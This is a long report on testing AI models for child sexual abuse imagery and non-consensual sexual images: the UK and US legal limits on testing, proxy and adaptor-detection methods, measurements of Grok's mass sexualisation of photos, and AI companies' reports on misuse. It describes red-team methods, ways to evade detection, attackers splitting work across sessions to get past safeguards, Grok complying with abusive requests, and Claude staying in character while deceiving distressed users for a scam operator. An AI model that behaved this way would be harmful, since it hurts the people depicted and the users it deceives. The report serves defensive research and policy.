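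Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, set out who may do what, mainly under US law:

| Who | Hold CSAM | Train a model on it | Generate it in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | No | No | No |
| AI developers and hosting companies | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | No |
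| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only law enforcement may directly test whether a model can produce sexual abuse imagery, and Kale and colleagues note that police may lack the money or technical skill to do so. Developers know their models best but cannot legally run this test. Some report testing harmless stand-ins, and others avoid the subject entirely. Most disclose little publicly, so a company that reports no failures of this kind may not have tested for them.

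### The British testing defence

In November 2025 the British government proposed letting some testers try to generate prohibited sexual images with AI models. In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office explained that companies were blocked from testing whether an AI system could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or faced serious legal risk if they did. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. The bill already allowed testing in investigations of image generators made for child abuse. The proposal extended this to any technology that someone might use to make prohibited material, including general-purpose models.

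The proposal became part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, as the law firm DWF notes in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to offences listed in section 112. These include making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating or sharing fake intimate images of adults.

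The Act does not limit authorisation to particular kinds of organisation. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, the government had technology firms and child safety charities in mind. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) names one candidate, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for reports of abuse images. Ministers could also authorise their own officials.

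The regulations will determine any conditions attached to an authorisation. They can also let ministers suspend or withdraw it, require testers to pay fees, and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government also planned to set up a group to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support testers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

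Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give ministers the power to make regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft. No regulations seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so apparently nobody can use the defence yet. Once the regulations exist, ministers can authorise each tester without going back to Parliament.

The Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI model built to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the testing defence could let approved organisations possess such models to examine them.

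A separate offence of making or supplying a tool for generating fake intimate images came into force in June. A supplier can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool on someone without their consent. Testing is an obvious step, but a company that tests by making fake nudes of real people may itself commit an offence.

For images of adults, testers may be able to avoid this problem by using photographs of volunteers who have consented to this use. A model usually can't detect consent from a photograph, so it should respond to a volunteer's photograph much as it would to a victim's, although some products may have extra protection for famous faces. This method can't be used for images of children, because children can't give that consent.

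### The American case for a safe harbour

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University who co-wrote a 2025 report on AI-generated CSAM, wants Congress to protect companies that test their models for it. Mithani (2025) reports her argument in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. She argues that the public would benefit from safer models because tens of millions of people use the major companies' models every day. But testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", she says, and they know that offenders don't face the same limits. A safe harbour, a narrow legal exemption for good-faith testing, would remove the risk of prosecution.

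The executive branch could also protect testers without an act of Congress. The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute them, much as it adopted a policy in 2022 of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. The president could also issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either. Pfefferkorn thinks private agreements between the department and individual companies would not scale. Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM has an exception for adversarial testing, but state exceptions do not protect against federal charges.

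An offender could pose as a safety researcher to gain immunity, so Pfefferkorn suggests limiting it to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. This would probably keep most impostors out, but it would also exclude independent researchers whom no company wants to hire. Companies would then decide who tests their products for a failure they would be embarrassed to find. The British approach, in which ministers choose the testers, avoids this problem but depends on ministers actually choosing them.

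Pfefferkorn has also met the political objection in Washington that a safe harbour would help big technology companies when Congress ought to punish them. This seems a poor reason to leave the law as it is, because Congress could protect testing and still hold companies responsible for what their products do.

OpenAI asked for similar protection in April 2026. Its *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) calls on states to create a safe harbour that covers safety research and red-teaming, and on federal policymakers to clearly protect good-faith red-teaming with images. The state safe harbour would not cover negligent or reckless conduct. OpenAI has an obvious interest in reducing its own legal risk, but any developer that wanted to test properly would share it.

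The same document proposes that states make clear that deliberately prompting a model for CSAM is a crime even when a safeguard blocks the request. This would help police stop offenders early. But if a state adopted that proposal without the safe harbour, a tester could commit a crime by entering a prompt that the safeguard successfully blocks. OpenAI cites a count of 45 states with laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025, so a company might need exemptions from dozens of state laws as well as the federal ones.

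Mithani found no federal protection for testers in September 2025, and no bill to create one seems to have come before Congress since. The Senate has passed a related bill to protect cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement, and the bill reached the House in May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim have introduced another bill on removing abuse material from AI training data, the Washington Examiner reports in *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*.

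A company that works in both Britain and the US would have to satisfy both legal systems, and British authorisation would presumably not protect its American staff. The offences may differ too. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, describes a divide between US and British law on AI-generated abuse images.

### Testing the parts and inferring the whole

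Developers who can't run the direct test can test for the component abilities instead. Thorn suggests that a model that can draw children and can also draw nude adults is capable of producing sexual images of children. Testers can check each ability separately, using ordinary pictures of children and, where the law allows it, adult content, without asking for the combination.

The inference rests on concept fusion, a model's ability to combine things it has only seen apart. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this with a harmless example, training image models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, but none of a blond person in glasses. The models could still draw a blond person in glasses if the training data contained enough examples.

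The inference can produce a false alarm because fusion depends on the amount of training data, and a model may know both concepts but not well enough to combine them. Testers also can't learn much from blond hair and glasses about how easily a model combines other pairs. As with proxy tasks in biology, they can't check the proxy without running the real test.

False reassurance is the more dangerous mistake. Testers might find that a model can't draw nude adults and conclude that it can't produce CSAM either. But the model may have the ability and only be blocked by a filter, which users of an open-weight model could remove. Or it may lack the ability until someone retrains it, as Kale and colleagues say offenders already do. Filtering the training data may not remove the ability either, because a model could still draw children in glasses after researchers had filtered out about 94% of the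 images of children.

The test can also miss the risk from products that edit photographs. Offenders use editing tools to sexualise innocent pictures of real children. The photograph already shows a child, so a model's inability to draw one from scratch offers little protection.

Even when the inference is correct, it is only about what the model can do. Two products could use the same model, which can draw both children and nude adults, yet one product's safeguards might fail on one abusive request in 100,000 and the other's on half. The test would give the same result for both, and the developers could probably have guessed that result from the training data. The test may help a developer decide what to train a model on, but it can't replace an attack success rate.

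Developers could lawfully test part of the safeguards by running the filter that screens written requests with the image generator disconnected. Choosing the test prompts is difficult. Kale and colleagues warn that prompts written by red teams may not resemble those of real offenders, that most organisations have no access to offenders' data, and that no public benchmark exists. They recommend that companies share the prompts they catch, for example through a programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety. Sharing these prompts would make tests more realistic.

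### Examining a model without making a picture

Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn published a different kind of substitute in April 2026. It concerns adaptors, small files that people attach to an open-weight image model to specialise it in a style, a person or a subject. Offenders make adaptors for CSAM, sometimes to depict a particular child. Websites that host adaptors need to find these adaptors before anyone downloads them, but can't lawfully try them out.

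The method, called Gaussian probing, needs only the original model and the adaptor. An image model of this type starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture emerges. The researchers attach the adaptor, feed in random noise without any written prompt, and record the activity inside the model at each step. They never turn the result into a picture. They then average the records:

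**signature = average, over many random inputs, of (average internal activity over all steps)**

A simple classifier learns to tell the signatures of harmful adaptors from those of harmless ones. It works if an adaptor trained on abuse images shifts the model's internal activity in a recognisable direction even without a prompt.

The researchers decided not to search for the inputs that best reveal harmful adaptors, a technique others have used for less sensitive subjects. Such inputs might lead a model towards producing CSAM, and a court might treat the search as intent to make it. The researchers also could not use an earlier image-free method, because it needs a few example images of the forbidden subject.

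The researchers first tested Gaussian probing on legal material. They trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the training settings so that the classifier could not rely on them. A simpler method, which uses the numbers stored in the adaptor directly, sometimes did better on new collections of images. But it could also tell apart two collections of ordinary pictures, which suggests that it was detecting differences between the collections rather than the subject of the pictures. With two of the three image models, Gaussian probing was close to guessing on that task, as it should be, and could still separate ordinary pictures from pornography.

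This difference mattered when the researchers imitated someone trying to evade detection. They took about 1,000 adaptors from a public website and rescaled the numbers in them to disguise how their makers had trained them. They measured accuracy as the chance that the classifier ranks a random adult adaptor above a random ordinary one (guessing would score 0.5). The simpler method's score fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.92 to 0.94.

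For the main test, authorised organisations held adaptors that offenders had made for CSAM, and the researchers never possessed them. Gaussian probing identified every one:

| Image model | CSAM adaptors tested | Missed | Highest miss rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 18 | 0 | 15% |
| Middle | 34 | 0 | 8% |
| Largest | 74 | 0 | 4% |

The last column gives the 95% upper bound, calculated as for any test without a failure. The bound is valid only if the adaptors are independent and typical of those that offenders will make next. If a few people made many of them, the true miss rate could be higher. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the results as evidence that the groups are separable, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in use. They withheld where the adaptors came from and how they were verified, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the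 result.

False alarms were also fairly rare. The classifier wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adaptors for the two smaller models and about 4% for the largest. The higher rate may be partly because security and computing limits allowed only four random inputs for that model instead of 512. The classifier also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of adult adaptors, but some of these may have been trained on abuse images.

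Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms, because a large site may receive hundreds of thousands of adaptors a month. Suppose 100 out of 100,100 new adaptors are for CSAM and the classifier catches them all. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the site will have 1,100 flagged adaptors, of which 9% are for CSAM. If it wrongly flags 4%, the site will have 4,100, of which about 2% are for CSAM. The site can't sort them by generating pictures, so it would need other evidence, such as descriptions and user reports, or help from the police. The method is therefore better for choosing which adaptors to investigate than for deciding which to ban.

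It also covers less than a developer needs to check before release. It detects whether someone trained an adaptor directly on abuse images. It was not designed to find harm that arises when users combine several harmless adaptors, and it doesn't show whether the original model could produce CSAM without an adaptor. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave that to further research, which they expect to be harder because there are fewer labelled examples to learn from.

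### The risk to testers

Direct testing could still harm testers even if the law permitted it. Kale and colleagues warn that seeing CSAM, and thinking like an offender to get a model to produce it, can cause trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder. Automated judges could reduce how much testers see, but someone has to check the judges, and few organisations are allowed to hold the images needed to train them.

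Researchers can take legal risks even if they generate no images. Looking for models that offenders have trained, or compiling lists of such models so that websites can block them, may mean visiting sites devoted to abuse. Even Thorn limits its red-teaming. David Rust-Smith, one of its engineers, told Mithani that it would do more if it could, but that nobody is sure which parts of the work are legally risky. When Thorn's own models perform badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to hold abuse imagery.

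Kale and colleagues describe 15 unsolved problems, several of which concern testing. Nobody knows how thoroughly a developer must clean its training data to stop a model from producing CSAM, or how to assess large numbers of models automatically. Methods for making a model resist harmful retraining often require training it on the task to be blocked, which most researchers can't lawfully do. Kale and colleagues want governments to let vetted institutions test models under secure conditions, and developers to work with hotlines and police in the meantime.

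One objection is that child safety needs existing methods applied more consistently rather than new ones. This is partly right, since a company can filter its training data, screen requests and act on users' reports without any change in the law. But it can't measure how well those safeguards work together, and applying them more consistently wouldn't solve that problem.

### What a passed test shows

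Passing a test is most reassuring when the model has no ability to depict a necessary element of CSAM, such as nudity. If nobody alters such a model, few people will get CSAM out of it, however hard they try. The result is more reassuring for a closed model than for an open-weight one, which offenders can retrain. Kale and colleagues say that most AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models.

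An adaptor that passes Gaussian probing doesn't resemble the known CSAM adaptors. That result is useful to a hosting site but is almost no evidence about the safety of a general-purpose product, whose users may never attach an adaptor. For such a product, what matters is how often its safeguards fail when someone asks for abuse images, and neither substitute measures that.

If Britain introduces the regulations, authorised testers could measure that failure rate for the first time outside law enforcement. They could also run the substitute tests on the same models and check whether the models that pass produce less abuse imagery. Until someone makes that comparison, a pass is a reason to think that one route to the harm is closed, but it is a weak basis for predicting how much abuse will occur.

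## Sexualised images made with Grok, set against the tests

A rough comparison between tests and misuse is already possible for pictures of adults. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and built into the social network X. Around New Year 2026, X users had it turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised ones, in public and on a huge scale. Researchers measured the results, and journalists tested how readily Grok complied. The tests came after the misuse, which limits what they can show about prediction, but this is the best-documented case with figures for both.

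### From an edit button to 4.4 million images

Grok could edit photographs long before the scandal. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) that, from about April 2025, users could ask for edits by tagging @Grok, the chatbot's account on X, which replied in public. In July, xAI introduced an image model that kept faces closer to the original. On 23–24 December, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took users to Grok's website.

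X and xAI told the commissioner they learned on 28 December that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual images. An apology for a picture of two young girls appeared on the @Grok account that day. Three days later, Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count the images that @Grok posted. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

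On 8 January, xAI limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers. xAI says that on the same day it also blocked the account from sexualising identifiable people, and that it extended the block to its other Grok products on 14 January. Conger and colleagues found that the public account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that Grok's app and website kept making sexual images in private, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's account. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

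### Why the estimates run from 65% to 3%

The Center for Countering Digital Hate randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that @Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million overall, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Of the sexualised images in the sample, 101 appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

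The sample is large enough that sampling error in the 65% figure is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 cases, and its plausible range is about 19,000 to 28,000 images. The definition of "sexualised" matters much more than sampling error. The Center included anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. It counted images whether or not the person had objected, so Musk's picture of himself would fit the definition, and it also counted images of people who were not real.

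*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report from the nonprofit AI Forensics, used a narrower measure over slightly earlier dates. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, and one of Google's models classified 53% of them as showing a person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images agreed with the model's proportions.

About 2% of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger, most of whom were not in minimal attire. News reports sometimes conflated this figure with the one for sexualised images. Bouchaud found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with 0.5% for the Center's broader category.

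AI Forensics repeated the measurement after the restrictions and found that the share in minimal attire on 13–14 January was below 10% (*AI-generated Image Abuse*, 2026).

The lowest estimate comes from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology. X had refused the researchers access to its data, so they used ten accounts to sample @Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March. They collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

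A conversation counted only if the user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok supplied it. This happened in 1,526 conversations, or 3.05%. In 57 of them the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding these lowers the figure to 2.94%. That claim is an imperfect test of consent, since a user can lie about who they are or have permission to edit a friend's photograph.

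| Measurement | Dates | What counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec–8 Jan | Sexualised people of any age or sex | 20,000 images | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | Sexualised women | 525,000 images | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 25 Dec–1 Jan | People in minimal attire | 20,000 images | 53% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 Jan | People in minimal attire | A later sample of images | Under 10% |
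| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb–27 Mar | Explicit requests for intimate images of real people, fulfilled | 50,041 conversations | 3% |

The difference in dates probably explains most of the gap between 53% and 3%. AI Forensics used one definition throughout and found that the share fell by more than four-fifths in about two weeks, during which xAI imposed its restrictions. The remaining difference, between under 10% and 3%, is harder to explain because nobody measured the same thing in both January and March. AI Forensics counted pictures of invented women in bikinis. The Delft researchers didn't, but they did count edits to someone's pose or body, even if the person remained fully dressed. Fontana and colleagues don't claim to know whether the abuse was rising or falling.

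The early figures don't separate images made with consent from those made without it, but this is unlikely to have inflated them greatly. Bouchaud found that when people tagged @Grok in a reply, 97.5% of them were replying to someone else's post. That figure covers every kind of request, including harmless questions, so it can't be used to calculate the exact share of sexualised images that lacked consent, but it makes it unlikely that most of the pictures were of the users themselves.

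The choice of denominator can change the result just as much. The 1,526 cases that make up 3% of image conversations are 0.07% of all conversations in the Delft data. The Guardian reports that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin found that nearly three-quarters of about 500 posts were requests for non-consensual images of women or minors. TechSpot reports another researcher's estimate that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. None of these figures measures how often Grok complied with abusive requests. Each share would also fall if users made many more harmless requests, even if the amount of abuse stayed the same.

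A share also doesn't show how many people were harmed. At least a quarter of the posts tagging @Grok in late December asked for an image, by Bouchaud's count, but only 2.5% of the Delft conversations contained one. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts requests and the second counts results. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that the 3% in March was a share of far fewer images.

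### How false flags nearly doubled a rate

The Delft study also shows that a fairly good automated judge can greatly overcount on real traffic. Fontana and colleagues had Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, examine all 50,041 conversations. It flagged 2,643, or 5.3%. A human annotator then reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed only 1,526. If the researchers had used the model's count alone, they would have reported a rate about 73% too high.

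If the annotator's decisions are correct, the model wrongly flagged 1,117 of about 48,500 harmless conversations, an error rate of 2.3%. Because harmless conversations outnumbered abusive ones by about 32 to 1, there were nearly as many false flags as real cases. In a collection where 65% of the images were truly sexualised, the same error rate would have raised the measured share by less than one percentage point. A judge accurate enough for a red-team exercise, where most requests are meant to be harmful, may therefore be far too inaccurate for measuring misuse after release.

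The human decisions are uncertain too. When three of the researchers labelled the same 200 conversations, they agreed fairly well but disagreed about whether some pictures were intimate and whether some people were real. Only one person reviewed the 2,643 flagged conversations, because the team wanted to limit how many members saw them.

People reviewed only 100 of the unflagged conversations, as part of the sample of 200 used to check the model. If 1% of the unflagged conversations were abusive, the researchers missed about 470 cases and the true rate was about 4%. They also had to drop the 1,436 conversations whose pictures had disappeared. Users or X may have deleted some of those pictures because they were abusive. If all the missing pictures were abusive, the rate would approach 6%. That assumption is extreme, but these omissions suggest that 3% is more likely to be too low than too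 high.

### Reuters tests the restrictions

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok in mid-January, as the restrictions were taking effect. They used photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, so everyone depicted had agreed to take part. They asked Grok to make the images sexually provocative or humiliating but did not ask for nudity or sex acts, which might have broken American law.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January. The reporters had made up stories in which the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. In 31 of those 45 cases, they had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that they would use the picture to degrade the person.

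Reuters asked the company for comment and ran a second round on 27–28 January, in which Grok fulfilled 29 of 43 requests (67%). Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from a change to the product or from chance. With samples of this size, the true change could have been anything from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 3, so the second round is weak evidence of improvement. Of the 24 requests that Grok didn't fulfil across both rounds, it described only seven as inappropriate. In other cases it returned an error message, gave no reply or drew a different person, so someone who tried again might have succeeded.

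The Reuters success rates of 67% and 82% measure how often Grok complied with an abusive request, while the Delft figure of 3% measures how many image conversations were abusive. If 4% of the people asking @Grok for an image wanted an abusive one and Grok complied with three-quarters of them, about 3% of image conversations would be abusive. Nobody has published the real share of abusive requests, so this example only shows that the two results are compatible. The results may also describe different products, because Reuters found that the public account had largely stopped posting such images while the chatbot continued to make them when asked.

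ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined all the identical or very similar requests that Reuters gave them. Grok, which did worst in the test, also had by far the most visible misuse. Experts on online harassment told Conger and colleagues that tools for making such pictures existed elsewhere, but that the scale and public nature of what happened on X were unique.

It would be a mistake to read much more into the match than that, for two reasons.

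The reporters told the chatbots that the people pictured had not consented, which makes a request easier to recognise as abusive. That makes Grok's compliance look worse, but it also makes its rivals' refusals look less impressive, since real offenders have no reason to mention the lack of consent. In December 2025, Wired had reported that users were exchanging tips for getting Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, and that this had worked in Wired's own limited tests.

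The other difficulty is that the rivals' images normally stay in private conversations. If ChatGPT had made thousands of such images in January, researchers sampling public posts would have found few of them. Even if the reporters had put all 98 requests to one rival and it had refused them all, that would not rule out such misuse, because by the rule of three its failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

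### What the companies had assessed beforehand

Tests from before the launch would make a more useful comparison, but the Canadian commissioner's report describes none that measured how often Grok fulfilled requests for sexualised images of real people. xAI may have run one privately. The company told the commissioner that it was exploring ways to expand its "pre-release evaluations", which suggests that it already had some.

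X and xAI both carried out privacy assessments. X's covered the image model of December 2024, and X did not update it for the July 2025 model until March 2026. In its assessment, xAI recognised that people might use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it badly misjudged the scale of the harm. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk because of its existing safeguards, and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them.

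X's reports to the European Union had a similar gap. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, but *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) finds that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". xAI had also signed the safety chapter of a voluntary EU code, which commits it to identifying risks from CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025.

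Regulators are still working out whether any of this broke the law:

| Regulator | Opened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's privacy commissioner | 15 January | Upheld the complaints in June but considered them unresolved |
| Ofcom (Britain) | 12 January | Open, with no findings on illegal content |
| European Commission | 26 January | Undecided |

Canada's privacy commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image model until they could show that their safeguards worked. They declined, but agreed to annual independent audits with statistics on how well the safeguards work. X had told the commissioner that its first measures cut violations by about half, but did not state the baseline. The commissioner's office has asked for the power to fine companies and issue binding orders.

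Ofcom, the British communications regulator, narrowed its case in October to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It has also decided that xAI is outside its jurisdiction. Digital Policy Alert notes that Ofcom announced its own audit of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices it controls. Those were almost the same weeks as the Delft study, so the audit could eventually allow a much better comparison of tests with misuse than Reuters's results do.

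### Demand, publishing and imitation

A simple test before the launch would almost certainly have exposed the problem. If Grok fulfilled 82% of such requests, as in Reuters's first round, a tester would have had less than a 1% chance of getting no image from three requests. X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who used innocent-looking words to get round the safeguards, but AI Forensics found that plain requests were enough. A competent red team would have found the problem quickly under either explanation.

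The red team could not have found out how many people would ask for such images. The commissioner's timeline lists no new image model between July and the surge, so a test in early December would probably have had much the same result as one in early January, yet the number of images rose fourteenfold between those dates. The new button, Musk's post, the news coverage and the holidays may all have contributed, but the daily totals don't show how much each did.

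AI Forensics found that verified users, who mostly pay for their status, made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on as before, the paywall alone would have cut the number of images by 78%. A red team working from a paid account would have measured no improvement, because the paywall doesn't change which requests Grok refuses.

A test of the model also leaves out publishing. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that used to be necessary: finding a capable tool, obtaining a photograph and uploading it, generating the image in private, and posting it somewhere else. With @Grok, a user could do all of this in one reply to the victim's post. The image was public as soon as it was generated, and the victim and their followers were likely to see it.

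Publishing pictures this way probably made each one more harmful. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children found by the Center for Countering Digital Hate were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

xAI had considered this step and dismissed it. It told the commissioner that @Grok needed no separate assessment, because the account was merely "an alternative means of access" to image generation and posting, which both already existed. The commissioner disagreed, rightly, since most of the reported abuse took place through that account. Microsoft's red team tests complete products for much the same reason. A judge that grades only the picture would give the same score to one delivered in private and one posted under the victim's photograph.

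Public replies also made the abuse easy to copy. Anyone who saw a sexualised image could usually see the request that had produced it, and the Dublin researcher found users coaching one another on what to ask for. This probably contributed to the surge, although nobody has measured how many people began by imitating a post. Users of a private chatbot can share methods too, but only outside the chatbot.

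By February and March the abuse had become more concentrated. The 1,526 cases in the Delft data came from 839 users. The 170 users who had made more than one abusive request accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active accounted for 20%, so X could have removed that share of the confirmed abuse by banning nine accounts, provided their owners did not come back under other names.

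## Misuse reported by AI companies

Anyone could count the images that Grok posted in public, but people mostly misuse text and coding models in private accounts, where often only the company running the model can see it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish regular reports on the offenders they catch. These reports let us check whether real misuse resembles what red teams usually look for, a single request that gets a plainly harmful answer.

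### How the companies find cases

Anthropic finds suspicious accounts through detection software, its enforcement staff, partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons work. Anthropic says these cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse".

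Propaganda and fraud make up more of the misuse that OpenAI reports. Four of the seven case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are about covert influence campaigns, and two are about scams. OpenAI's investigators compare what users typed with what they find online. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), they started from AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a fake think tank.

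The misuse that Google's Threat Intelligence Group reports is mostly hacking. The group draws on activity in Gemini, its own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins, according to its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about) that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that. CyberInsider reports that in September Google described a criminal who took under six hours to build and launch a large operation for stealing login details, using a team of AI agents.

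A company will find hackers if it investigates break-ins and propagandists if it follows up suspicious social media posts. Differences between companies' reports therefore don't show that hackers prefer Claude and propagandists prefer ChatGPT.

### What 832 banned accounts did

The most detailed figures come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches what each account did to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

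Red teams already look for much of this activity. Two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malicious software. About 65% used it to disguise files or code, and 55% to disable or bypass security tools. Scale AI's 1,849 test prompts covered similar activities. Among the accounts that Anthropic caught, then, misuse for hacking did not consist mainly of innocent-looking requests.

The misuse was less like Scale's single-message test in form. The median account used Claude for 16 different techniques, and 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. We can't work out how many attackers would finish from the refusal rate for single prompts, because an attacker can rephrase a refused request or do that part without AI. If any refusal stopped the attacker for good, a model that refused one request in ten would help only about 19% of attackers with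 all 16 techniques.

The number of techniques was a poor indicator of danger either way it was compared with risk. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The scores correlated only weakly with the number of techniques (0.27). A spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score, though it used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. Its operators had built software around Claude that let it carry out successive stages of an attack. According to the trade publication MSSP Alert, they targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six points in each attempt.

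A red team that grades answers one at a time would miss what made this campaign dangerous, so the records support Scale's advice to test models as coding agents and grade whole conversations. The risk scores deserve some caution because they are Anthropic's own assessments, which used Claude to grade the attackers' technical skill, and they don't measure damage.

### Ordinary requests and split-up projects

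Other cases are further from the usual red-team test. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of over 20 dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. Anthropic says the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play product and the deception wasn't visible within any one exchange, so a judge reading single replies would have found little to flag. Yet in a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, some with users who were seriously ill or in distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A red team could have found that failure if it had tested for it.

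Anthropic also cites a Russian procurement manager's use of Claude as an example of misuse that is hard to spot. The manager used Claude to look up suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic says each request seemed mundane. But the manager also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls, so at least some of the work was easy to recognise as misuse.

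A weapons cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. Its members hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

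Some offenders make little effort to hide what they are doing. OpenAI banned a network, probably in Cambodia, that ran a romance scam on Indonesian men. Its members used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages and produce daily reports with a "kill" value for each victim, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. At least one user asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence is what the scammers typed.

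Ordinary requests only partly hide real misuse, because many of these projects also included revealing requests. Grading whole conversations would catch more of these projects, but catching someone who spreads the work over several sessions or accounts requires monitoring that connects them.

### Faster attacks and lone attackers

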